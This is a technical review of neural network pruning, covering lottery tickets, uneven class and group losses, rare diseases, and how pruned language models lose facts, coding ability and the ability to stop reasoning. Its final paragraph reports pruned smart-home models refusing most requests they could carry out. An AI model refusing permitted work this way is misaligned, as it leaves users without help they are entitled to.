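At 59% sparsity, a random choice of weights was good enough. At 95%, the schedule could not make up for a poor choice, and iterative pruning was more than 3 points ahead. But its mask did no better than a random one when the remaining weights were given new random values. The same mask matched the accuracy of iterative pruning when combined with weights from early in the training of a dense network. Accuracy at high sparsity therefore depends on how well the mask and the starting weights fit each other.

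*Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks* (2022) found a similar limit at 99% sparsity. Over five cycles of the learning rate, the accuracy of a ResNet-20 with a fixed mask rose only from 63.0% to 64.1%. When the mask could change in each cycle, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 67.6%.

Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026), in *AC/DC on a Budget*, examined why letting removed weights return helps in a method that alternates between dense and sparse training. Many of the returning weights had unusually large gradients, so they could grow, change sign and enter the next mask. Nittala and colleagues matched the original method's accuracy after replacing most of the dense training with phases that restored only a small share of the weights, those with the largest gradients. Temporarily restoring weights thus helps to find a good sparse network, even though the final network does not keep most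 of them.

The 2026 results give little reason to expect a large improvement over a dense network. Johannsen used iterative magnitude pruning and retrained the sparse networks from their initial values. With 10% of the weights left, they came within 1.15 percentage points of the full network's performance. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) removed the smallest weights of a trained ResNet-18 in one step, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained the network on CIFAR-10, with no clear gain. The paper also reports accuracy on images with added blur, noise and similar corruptions.

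| Sparsity | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.62% | 65.71% |
| 50% | 94.63% | 65.87% |
| 80% | 94.46% | 64.14% |
| 90% | 94.13% | 62.94% |
| 95% | 93.38% | 61.52% |

At 80% sparsity, accuracy fell by 0.16 points on normal images and 1.57 points on corrupted ones. In a separate comparison at the same sparsity, iterative magnitude pruning scored 94.25% and the dense network 94.53%. Lottery tickets scored 94.39%, and networks with the same mask but new random initial values scored 94.33%, so the original initial values made almost no difference.

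Kim also tested replacing a dense network with a pruned one in a working system. The system accepts confident answers and refers the rest to a person, with the cut-off set so that the dense network refers about 10% of images. Switching to the iteratively pruned network changed the decision for 9% of images. Kim does not attribute all these changes to sparsity, since networks with similar accuracy can differ in their confidence for other reasons. Still, networks with the same average accuracy can behave differently, and the average can also hide unequal losses across classes.

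Removing weights can occasionally help without any retraining. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) tested small networks that each distinguish two classes, such as the digits 0 and 1. Most networks for 0 and 1 lost no measurable performance even with 99% of their weights removed. On some tasks, pruning appeared to reduce overfitting, and extra training cannot explain this because the networks were not retrained. However, these tasks are very easy, and the suggested explanation, that small weights had encoded accidental patterns in the training images, is a guess.

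Iterative pruning is still useful for finding strong sparse networks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes it as the approach that most consistently finds the strongest ones, compared with other sparse networks of the same size. The networks it finds may be no better than a well-trained dense network.

### Generalisation and earlier tasks

All these experiments train and test networks on a single task, so none measures forgetting. Pruning raised VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 94.1%, but this does not show that the network would retain more of that accuracy after training on another task. He and colleagues describe the collapsed phase as the forgetting of useful information, but that loss comes from removing weights, not from training on another task.

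Pruning could either reduce or increase forgetting. If it leads to a flatter solution, the curvature h in the estimate ½·h·d² is smaller, so a later task that moves the weights by the same distance d would do less damage. But a sparse network has fewer weights to share between tasks, so the new task may have to move each of them further. A network that is too small to fit wrong labels may also be too small to learn the new task well, and could then appear to forget less only because it has learned less.

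A direct test of whether pruning reduces forgetting would take a pruned network, a normally trained dense network and a dense network given the same repeated training as the pruned one, and train all three on a second task to the same accuracy. Comparing how much accuracy each loses on the first task would show whether pruning helps retention, and whether it helps more than the extra training does. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) mentions earlier work in which sparse subnetworks reduced forgetting in language models. That work does not replace the test, because a mask that limits which weights new training can change may protect old knowledge without improving generalisation.

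## What pruned image classifiers get wrong

A pruned network can nearly match a dense network's average accuracy and still make different mistakes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues looked for these differences by class and by image in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). Despite the title, they measured losses from pruning rather than forgetting, since no network learned a second task.

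### Thirty networks at each sparsity

Two dense networks that start from different random weights disagree on some images. To separate this variation from the effect of pruning, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks from scratch at each sparsity and compared the groups. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training, and a removed weight could return if later updates made it large again. Their main test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

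For each class, they subtracted the network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They used Welch's t-test, which compares the means of two groups, to check whether this difference changed between the dense and pruned networks. They counted a class as shifted if chance alone would produce a change that large at most 5% of the time. For each image, they also compared the most common prediction of the 30 dense networks with that of the 30 pruned ones. They called the images on which the two differed "pruning identified exemplars", shortened here to "affected images".

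| | Accuracy | Shifted classes | Affected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

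At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by only 4 points, but the most common prediction changed for a tenth of the images. An invented example with ten equally large classes shows how a small average loss can hide a large local one:

| | Each of eight classes | Ninth class | Tenth class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pruned | 90% | 85% | 75% | 88% |
| Shift relative to the average | +2 | −3 | −13 | 0 |

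In this example, the average falls by 2 points while the tenth class loses 15. Eight classes lose nothing, but each rises relative to the average, and with 30 networks on each side the test could mark all ten as shifted. For the same reason, the 637 shifted classes were not necessarily all damaged. Some ImageNet classes gained relative to the average, but the typical relative loss was far larger than the typical gain, so the damage was more concentrated than the benefit.

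Some of the counts are also close to chance. With a 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 classes would count as shifted even if pruning had no effect. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 hardly changes a network, yet that row has 58 shifted classes and 2,019 affected images. The results at 30% sparsity are therefore weak evidence of uneven damage, while those at 70% and 90% are far above chance. On CIFAR-10, no more than two of the ten classes shifted at any sparsity. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the pruned network still had enough weights for this easier task.

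### What the affected images have in common

Most of the affected images were difficult before pruning. A dense network correctly classified only 39.8% of the images affected at 90% sparsity, compared with 81.2% of the others. It correctly classified 26.2% of those affected at 30% sparsity, so light pruning mainly changes answers that were already unreliable. Hooker and colleagues describe the higher accuracy without the affected images as better generalisation, but removing those images only makes the test easier and doesn't change the network.

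They also asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images, half affected and half not, without telling them which were which.

| Property | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Category very similar to others | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Drawing, sculpture or other abstract form | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.72% | 14.37% |

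A photograph of a canoe and a paddle has only one correct label in ImageNet, although a person might accept either. If pruning changes the network's answer from one to the other, accuracy may fall without the network becoming less useful. Confusing a rock crab with a fiddler crab, however, is a real error. Images that require such fine distinctions were much more common among those affected by pruning, but poor-quality images were not.

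### Corrupted and naturally difficult images

All these tests used images from the training distribution. Hooker and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on artificially corrupted copies of such images and on 7,500 unaltered photographs that other researchers selected because classifiers tend to get them wrong. The table gives accuracy on some of these tests. The last column is the fall in accuracy as a share of the dense network's accuracy.

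| Test images | Dense | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Relative fall at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.68% | 75.02% | 72.60% | 5% |
| Changed brightness | 69.49% | 67.50% | 64.12% | 8% |
| Zoom blur | 37.16% | 34.60% | 31.78% | 14% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 42.01% | 32.88% | 28% |
| Impulse noise | 42.23% | 37.91% | 25.29% | 40% |
| Naturally difficult | 0.89% | 0.51% | 0.36% | 60% |

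Heavy pruning made the networks more sensitive to every corruption, and most of all to noise in individual pixels. The 60% drop in the last row is based on few photographs, as the number classified correctly fell from about 67 to 27. The share of difficult photographs with the correct label among the network's five best guesses fell from 7.56% to 4.47%, which is firmer evidence of the same weakness.

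Moderate sparsity does not always have this drawback. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) reports that networks with 10% to 50% sparsity, whose connections change during training, can consistently do better than dense ones on corrupted images and video. *A Winning Hand* (2021) also argues that compression can make networks more robust to data from other distributions. Kim's lottery tickets lost accuracy on corrupted images only at higher sparsity.

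### Pruning compared with lower precision

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Hooker and colleagues conclude that it is safer than pruning for sensitive uses, because the fixed-point network shifted 119 classes and the 90% sparse network shifted 637. But these two networks differ by nearly 4 points in accuracy. A 30% sparse network with the same accuracy as the quantised one (76.46%) shifted only 68 classes.

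The case for quantisation is stronger when the memory savings are similar. Storing 32-bit weights in 8 bits reduces them to a quarter of their size. Pruning to 70% sparsity shifted 372 classes, and the remaining weights and a bitmap of their positions still take up about a third of the original memory. The pruned networks could also adapt during training, while the quantised ones had no further training. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, cites two comparisons in language models that also found pruning riskier, but it describes the effect of compression on bias as an open question.

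### Why some groups lose more than others

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain unequal losses with the same Taylor expansion that underlies Optimal Brain Damage, applied to each group of images separately. If pruning changes the weights by a total distance D, then

rise in a group's loss ≤ G × D + ½ × H × D² + smaller terms

G is the size of the gradient of the loss on that group's data, and H is the largest curvature of that loss in any direction. The gradients of individual groups can be large at the end of training even when the average gradient over all the data is zero, because they can cancel out.

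Suppose that 80% of the images come from group A and 20% from group B, and that a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.1 for A and −0.4 for B. The average gradient is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. Removing the weight changes it by −0.5, so, ignoring curvature, A's loss falls by 0.05 and B's rises by 0.2, while the average loss stays the same. Small groups are more exposed to harm from pruning because their gradients must be larger to cancel out in the average. B has a quarter as many images as A, so its gradient must be four times as large.

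Curvature depends partly on how certain the predictions are. For a classifier with two labels, Tran and colleagues' bound on H includes p(1 − p), which also appeared in the one-weight classifier. It is largest at p = 0.5, where a small change in the weights can easily reverse the prediction.

Tran and colleagues tested the explanation on face photographs labelled by ethnicity. White faces made up 42% of the images, and a mixed category called "Others" made up 7%. "Others" had larger gradients and curvature from the start. As they pruned a ResNet-18, its accuracy on White faces held steady or rose, while its accuracy on "Others" dropped sharply.

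The formula gives only an upper limit. If the weight in the example had been −0.5, removing it would have helped B and harmed A. The expansion is also unreliable for changes as large as removing 90% of a network's weights. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested how well the size of the gradient predicts the accuracy each class loses in a vision transformer, an image classifier with the same basic architecture as a language model. At 90% sparsity, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.38, which leaves much of the variation between classes unexplained.

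As a remedy, Tran and colleagues propose retraining under the constraint that every group's loss equals the overall loss. Equalising the gradients and curvatures directly took more than ten times as long. In one test, a small network classified faces by ethnicity, and the groups were age ranges. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

| | Accuracy, 50% sparsity | Gap | Accuracy, 90% sparsity | Gap |
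|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 54.5% | 18.6 | 55.9% | 13.4 |
| Remedy after pruning | 53.2% | 16.1 | 47.2% | 5.0 |
| Remedy before and after pruning | 54.1% | 14.4 | 48.4% | 7.3 |

At 90% sparsity, the remedy narrowed the gap but lowered overall accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Without the remedy, the gap was smaller at 90% sparsity than at 50%, so this test does not show that pruning made the network less fair. Tran and colleagues report that in larger networks the remedy narrowed the gaps with little or no extra loss of accuracy.

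### How far the damage depends on the method

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, argue that high sparsity does not always increase bias. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise 40 attributes in celebrity photographs. To prune it, they ranked weights across the whole network instead of within each layer, and they trained for longer than earlier studies. Accuracy was 90.4% for the dense network and 91.3% at 95% sparsity.

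Their main measure, bias amplification, is how far a network exaggerates a link between an attribute and a group. If 60% of the people who wear glasses are men, but men make up 65% of those the network labels as wearing glasses, the amplification is 5 points. Bias amplification rose only slightly at 90% to 95% sparsity and more clearly above that, even though average accuracy at 99.5% sparsity was higher than the dense network's.

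The images whose predicted labels changed after pruning were mostly ones the dense network had been unsure about, so researchers can find risky images without training many pruned networks. Iofinova and colleagues took the 5% of images on which the dense network was least certain and replaced their predictions with the correct labels. This reduced the average bias amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%.

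Pruning can also damage classes unevenly when every class has the same number of images. In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) measured how far each class's accuracy was from the average, as a share of that average. If two classes fall from 90% and 70% to 70% and 50%, the gap stays at 20 points, but each class's distance from the average grows from an eighth of the average to a sixth. By this measure, heavy pruning widened the differences between classes, especially on harder datasets and in smaller networks. Lighter pruning narrowed them and often raised accuracy, but the pruned networks had extra training, which may account for some of this benefit.

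Pruning can do further damage when an engineer removes the same share of weights from every layer. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) attributes most of the uneven damage in small intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic, to a fixable flaw in this method. The paper doesn't dispute the results of Hooker and colleagues, who studied networks with thousands of weights in the first layer and used a standard pruning program that leaves that layer unpruned. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) reports that adjusting the rate and order of pruning suppressed the collapse of individual classes in VGG-16.

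Retraining also complicates the comparison. Zhang fine-tuned a dense vision transformer in the same way as the pruned ones. Fine-tuning alone changed the accuracy of individual classes about as much as pruning to 70% sparsity changed it further, with standard deviations of 5.3 and 5.7 points respectively. At 90% sparsity, the differences between classes were mostly real, and two pruning methods damaged largely the same classes. Hooker and colleagues avoided the effect of fine-tuning by training every network from scratch.

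In another test, Zhang removed 70% of the weights without retraining, so that any drop in accuracy could come only from the missing weights. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48%. It returned to 92% when Zhang restored the removed weights within the part of the dense network that was enough to recognise alligators. Across 100 classes, restoring the corresponding weights for each class, a few per cent of the total, reversed 93% of the fall in the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%.

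### Rare diseases

Medical images are a harder test because some of the rarest conditions are among the most important to detect. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, repeated the 30-network design on two large collections of chest X-rays, pruning by magnitude without retraining. Average performance did not drop significantly until 60% or 65% sparsity, but performance on rare diseases generally fell sooner. The more common a disease was in the training data, the higher the sparsity tended to be when its score had fallen by a fifth, with a correlation of 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times as common among the X-rays affected by pruning as among the rest.

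Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, found the same tendency across four pruning methods, two networks, and chest and skin images. The link with frequency was stronger for some methods than for others. SNIP, which scores each weight by its value times its gradient, preserved performance best, while with magnitude pruning performance collapsed suddenly at high sparsity. This difference may not be due only to which weights were removed, because the SNIP networks were trained after pruning and the magnitude-pruned networks were not.

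### Wrong labels and rare but correct examples

Pruned networks fit atypical examples less closely, which helped when Jin and colleagues trained networks on wrong labels but is harmful when the examples are correctly labelled cases of a rare disease. A training set might contain ten X-rays of a rare condition and ten healthy X-rays mislabelled as that condition. Both groups are small and unlike most of the data, and a network needs capacity to fit either. Magnitude pruning has no way to keep what the network learned from the correctly labelled X-rays and discard what it learned from the mislabelled ones.

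An engineer could remove the affected images from the data as errors, or give them more weight in training as valuable examples. Holste and colleagues leave both options open. The volunteers' judgements of the ImageNet photographs are a reason to check the images first. A fifth of the affected images had bad labels, so deleting them all would discard about four adequately labelled images for every bad one.

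Holste and colleagues showed six radiologists 240 X-rays, half of which were X-rays whose classification was affected by pruning. The radiologists fully agreed with the labels of 55% of the affected X-rays and 57.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

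## Which abilities language models lose when pruned

A pruned language model loses facts it learned in training well before it loses the ability to use information in its prompt. For example, pruning can remove the name of a novel's author from the weights, but the model can still copy the name if the prompt supplies it. This difference is easy to miss in an average score, as are the unequal losses between image classes.

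### Pruning without full retraining

Iterative magnitude pruning retrains the network after every round, which takes too much compute for most models with billions of weights. Removing the smallest weights in a single step takes little compute but works badly. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) tested this method in *SparseGPT* on OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights. The model stayed accurate only with up to 10% of its weights removed, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

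One reason is that the inputs to different weights vary greatly in size. In models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few internal signals are around 100 times as large as the rest, and the model's predictions depend on them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore included the input in the score. Their method, Wanda, removes the weights with the lowest values of

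score = |weight| × size of the weight's input

An input's size is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a small sample of text, called calibration text. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on an input of 20 and a weight of 2 on an input of 1. Its output is 10 + 2 = 12. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which leaves an output of 2, while Wanda removes the weight with the smaller product, which leaves 10. If the only goal is to preserve one neuron's output, Wanda's score ranks the weights in the same order as Optimal Brain Damage's ½·h·w², because the curvature h is then proportional to the squared size of the input.

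Wanda compares weights only within the same neuron, so at 50% sparsity every neuron loses half its inputs. This gave a 7-billion-weight Llama model a perplexity of 7.26, versus 7.95 when weights were compared across a whole layer.

Wanda leaves the remaining weights as they were, while SparseGPT corrects them. It takes one layer at a time and minimises

sum of (dense layer's output − pruned layer's output)²

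over the calibration text. The correction is the Optimal Brain Surgeon adjustment. For a deleted weight w in position m, it is

change in the weights = −w / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ × column m of H⁻¹

where H holds the products of every pair of inputs, summed over the text. Two weights therefore have a large cross term if their inputs usually rise and fall together. The adjustment is exact here because a layer's squared error is quadratic in its weights.

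Each neuron loses different weights, so each would need its own inverse matrix. SparseGPT avoids this by going through the inputs in a fixed order and correcting only the weights later in that order, so all the neurons in a layer can share one sequence of inverses. Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B to 60% sparsity in under 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, with little increase in perplexity.

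Sun and colleagues compared the methods at 50% sparsity. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks, in per cent.

| | Llama, 7 billion weights | Llama, 65 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 59.99 | 66.97 |
| Magnitude pruning | 46.94 | 62.74 |
| SparseGPT | 54.94 | 66.30 |
| Wanda | 54.21 | 66.67 |

The larger model lost much less than the smaller one. Wanda matched SparseGPT with far less computation. It scored the larger model's weights in 6 seconds, while SparseGPT took about 23 minutes.

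### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

On these averages, a large model seems to lose almost nothing at 50% sparsity. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) tests separate abilities for losses. The researchers, some of whom also worked on the 2022 study of pruning and generalisation, pruned six models from three families with SparseGPT and repeated the tests with Wanda. Their main results are averages over four of the models, which have 13 to 33 billion weights each.

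They used four kinds of test:

- **Closed-book questions** give the model only a question, such as who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*.
- **Open-book questions** add a passage that contains the answer.
- **Overriding questions** add a passage with a made-up answer that contradicts the known fact, and the model has to give the made-up one.
- **Function learning** gives the model 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label, and asks it to label a new set of numbers. A randomly chosen rule produces the labels, so remembered facts are no help.

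The goal for each test was to find the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the dense models' accuracy. The 5% is relative, so a score of 60% could fall to 57%.

| Test | Data | Highest sparsity within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book | TriviaQA, shorter passages | 50% |
| Open-book | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
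| Overriding | DisentQA | 70% |
| Function learning | Linear rule | 60% |
| Function learning | Small neural network | 60% |
| Function learning | Decision tree | 70% |

A model can answer an open-book question from memory and ignore the passage, so those two rows measure recall and use of the passage together. The overriding questions separate the two abilities, because answering from memory gives the wrong answer. Pruning raised the accuracy of one OPT model on these questions by 9.7%. Weaker memory may have interfered less with the model's use of the passage, though the experiment did not test this.

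To test whether pruning did little harm to function learning only because the tasks were easy, Jin and colleagues added more numbers to each example until the linear task was almost impossible to learn. Pruning still did little harm. However, a model that scores close to chance has little accuracy left to lose, so results on the hardest versions are weaker evidence against this explanation than results on the moderately hard ones.

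Smaller dense models showed the same pattern. In the OPT family, whose models were all trained on the same amount of text, going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion lowered accuracy on closed-book questions by more than 5%. On open-book questions, even the model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5%. Fact recall may therefore depend on how many weights a model has, whether or not it was pruned. The paper estimates that a model can shrink by about 30% in either way before fact recall suffers. For dense models this is only a guess, since the next OPT model below 30 billion weights is 57% smaller.

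Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of weights a model needs grows with the number of unrelated facts it stores, as it would if each weight could hold only a limited amount of information. Learning from examples in the prompt might need only one modest set of weights for all tasks. They tested neither idea.

They also pruned the two main kinds of layer separately in a Llama model with 13 billion weights. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position on its own. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced closed-book accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, while both harmed function learning by similar amounts. This fits other evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. But this model has about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights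 also removed about twice as many weights.

### Knowledge that perplexity misses

Researchers often judge a pruned model by its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(p) over all tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

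A pruned model can lose a fact with little change in its perplexity, because most tokens in ordinary text follow from grammar and context, and few depend on a particular fact. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens contains one surname that the dense model predicts with a probability of 0.9 and the pruned model with 0.001. The loss on that token rises by ln(900), or about 6.8. Averaged over the passage, the rise is only 0.0068, which increases a perplexity of 10 to about 10.07.

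Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, cite LLM-KICK, a benchmark that showed such losses. Models at 25% to 30% sparsity did much worse on knowledge questions, although their perplexity had hardly risen. Kodathala and Vunnam then ran two of the benchmark's tests on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, at about 43% sparsity. FreebaseQA requires the model to supply facts, while MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, so guessing scores 25%.

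| | FreebaseQA | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 50.56% | 77.38% | 9.72 |
| 2:4 pattern | 0.22% | 31.35% | 103.01 |
| 4:8 pattern | 1.33% | 36.29% | 60.67 |
| Sparsity chosen layer by layer | 25.16% | 56.67% | 19.06 |

In the last row, a second language model set how much to prune from each layer, and the program undid any step that raised perplexity by more than 15%. The pruned model still lost half its score on facts.

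Perplexity rose sharply in every pruned model, so it did reflect the damage here. The two fixed patterns also used magnitude pruning, which is known to work badly on language models, so their collapse is little evidence about Wanda or SparseGPT. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same study, provides better evidence that knowledge tests can give different results. With sparsity chosen layer by layer, it kept 62% of its MMLU score but only 6% of its FreebaseQA score. Pruning evidently harms the ability to recognise an answer in a list less than the ability to produce one.

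### The choice of calibration text

Wanda and SparseGPT use a small sample of text to estimate which weights matter, so an ability may disappear because nothing in the sample required it. Xu, Xing and colleagues (*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, 2026) pruned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to 60% sparsity, using 128 passages from a different source each time. The table gives the score of each model pruned with SparseGPT as a percentage of the dense model's score.

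| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web pages | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mostly code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

When pruned with web pages, the usual choice, the model lost almost all its ability to write code. With the mix, it kept half of that ability, and its general score was only one point lower. Both models had the same sparsity, so the number of weights removed cannot explain the difference. A researcher who tested only common sense would have seen almost no effect.

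The choice of text matters less at low sparsity. The mix beat web pages by an average of 4.6 points across the four abilities at 30% sparsity, and by 18.8 points at 60%. The choice also matters less for Wanda, which kept only 14.7% of the model's coding ability even with the mix. Wanda uses the text only to measure the size of each input, while SparseGPT also uses it to correct the remaining weights.

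Even the best calibration text in the main comparison preserved no more than 61% of the general score, which combines a factual quiz with a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

### Reasoning that does not end

Recent models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and pruning can lower their accuracy. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that many of the errors have a cause other than worse reasoning. They pruned three reasoning models with SparseGPT and tested them on hard mathematics problems that the dense versions had solved, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer.

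| Model | Sparsity | Correct | Did not finish | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen, 7 billion weights | 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| | 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, 14 billion weights | 50% | 89.2% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| | 60% | 74.3% | 16.4% | 9.3% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion weights | 50% | 79.3% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| | 60% | 63.6% | 29.8% | 6.6% |

Between 50% and 60% sparsity, nearly all the extra failures were answers that never finished. In the smallest DeepSeek model at 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. The model then kept checking and repeating itself until it ran out of tokens.

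On competition problems, raising the token limit to 65,536 cut the share of unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5% at 50% sparsity, but accuracy hardly changed. At 60% and 70% sparsity, the share of unfinished answers barely fell.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a pruned model could still end its reasoning at the right point. They gave it the dense model's correct reasoning up to where the dense model had stopped. The pruned model assigned the end-of-reasoning marker a probability above 0.92 at 60% sparsity, but only about 0.04 at 70%. So a moderately pruned model can still stop after correct reasoning, but it starts repeating itself before it reaches a point where it would stop. At 60% sparsity, a paragraph that repeated earlier text was followed by another that did so 33% of the time, compared with 3% in the dense model.

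Nguyen and colleagues reduced the looping by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals as it ran, which improved accuracy without retraining. This would not have worked if pruning had destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. But more than half the unfinished attempts did not contain the right answer, and the problems that a pruned model finishes are probably the easier ones, so some of the lost accuracy must come from weaker reasoning.

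### A reported gain in instruction following

Some papers, including Kodathala and Vunnam's, repeat Martra's (2025) claim that pruning can improve a model's ability to follow instructions. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, Martra removed whole neurons from the feed-forward layers of two small Llama models, scoring each neuron by the difference between its highest and lowest incoming weights. IFEval measures instruction following, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. All benchmark scores are in per cent.

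| Model | Neurons removed | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0% | 10.4 | 31.1 | 6.6 |
| | 40% | 15.2 | 26.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 billion weights | 0% | 9.4 | 56.1 | 26.8 |
| | 10% | 13.1 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| 1 billion weights, trained to follow instructions | 0% | 36.4 | 45.6 | 33.9 |
| | 40% | 14.6 | 26.1 | 1.7 |

The paper reports relative gains of 46% and 39%, but both are under 5 points because the models started near the bottom of the scale. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions. The one instruction-trained model lost more than half its score and ended level with the pruned model that lacked this training. Nobody would deploy models without instruction training as assistants, so the last two rows matter most in practice.

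Martra suggests that pruning acted as regularisation and removed accidental patterns. A simpler explanation is that damaged text may meet some of IFEval's requirements by accident, since they are ones a program can verify, such as avoiding commas. The IFEval scores are consistent with both explanations. They also depend on how the neurons were chosen. When neurons were chosen using any of three other weight-based measures, removing only 10% of them ruined the smaller model.

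Martra gives a similar explanation for an apparent gain in truthfulness. One version of the TruthfulQA benchmark measures how much probability a model puts on true answers rather than false ones. Pruning made the smaller model less certain, which evened out its probabilities and raised its score from 37.7% to 46.6%. The model still picked the single correct answer only about 23% of the time, as it had before pruning.

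### How much retraining restores

At moderate sparsity, further training can repair much of the damage. Sun and colleagues took the 7-billion-weight Llama model pruned with Wanda, kept the removed weights at zero and trained the model on more web text. They either updated all the remaining weights or used LoRA, which freezes those weights and trains a small set of added ones.

| | 50% sparsity, zeros anywhere | 2:4 pattern |
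|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 54.21% | 48.53% |
| LoRA, 12 hours on one processor | 56.53% | 54.46% |
| All weights, 3 days on four processors | 58.15% | 56.19% |
| Dense, no further training | 59.99% | 59.99% |

Updating all the weights closed about two-thirds of the gap in both cases. The average does not show which abilities came back, and the dense model did not get the same extra training, which might have changed its score too.

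Retraining recovers much less at extreme sparsity. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used Wanda to remove 90% of the weights in Llama 2 7B, which raised its perplexity from 5.47 to 6,477. Retraining all the remaining weights on 67 million tokens lowered it to 31.27. Removing the weights in 32 stages instead, with a little training after each, gave 20.98.

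Gradual pruning did much less to preserve accuracy on seven tasks. The dense model averaged 60.2%, the Wanda model 32.6% and the gradually pruned one 38.8%. Gradual pruning avoided 81% of the rise in average surprise but only 23% of the fall in accuracy. A short period of training on web text restores a damaged model's ability to produce plausible sentences much faster than it restores the model's knowledge.

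In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured which abilities pruned Qwen models still lacked after fine-tuning for a specific job. The models had to turn requests such as "dim the bedroom light to 50" into commands. The dense models received the same fine-tuning, so it cannot explain the difference between dense and pruned models.

At 50% pruning, the ordinary models lost 21.1 points of accuracy in choosing the operation and 24.2 in choosing the device. They lost 14.5 points in naming the setting to change and 20.7 in giving its value. Operations and settings come from a short list that recurs throughout the training data, but the right device and value depend on the particular home and request.

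Some models also refused more requests that they could have carried out. Qwen3-4B refused 7.7% of such requests before pruning, and 56.2% or 80.8% after 50% pruning and retraining, depending on the pruning method. The version that refused 80.8% also refused 99.9% of impossible requests, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test with only impossible requests.

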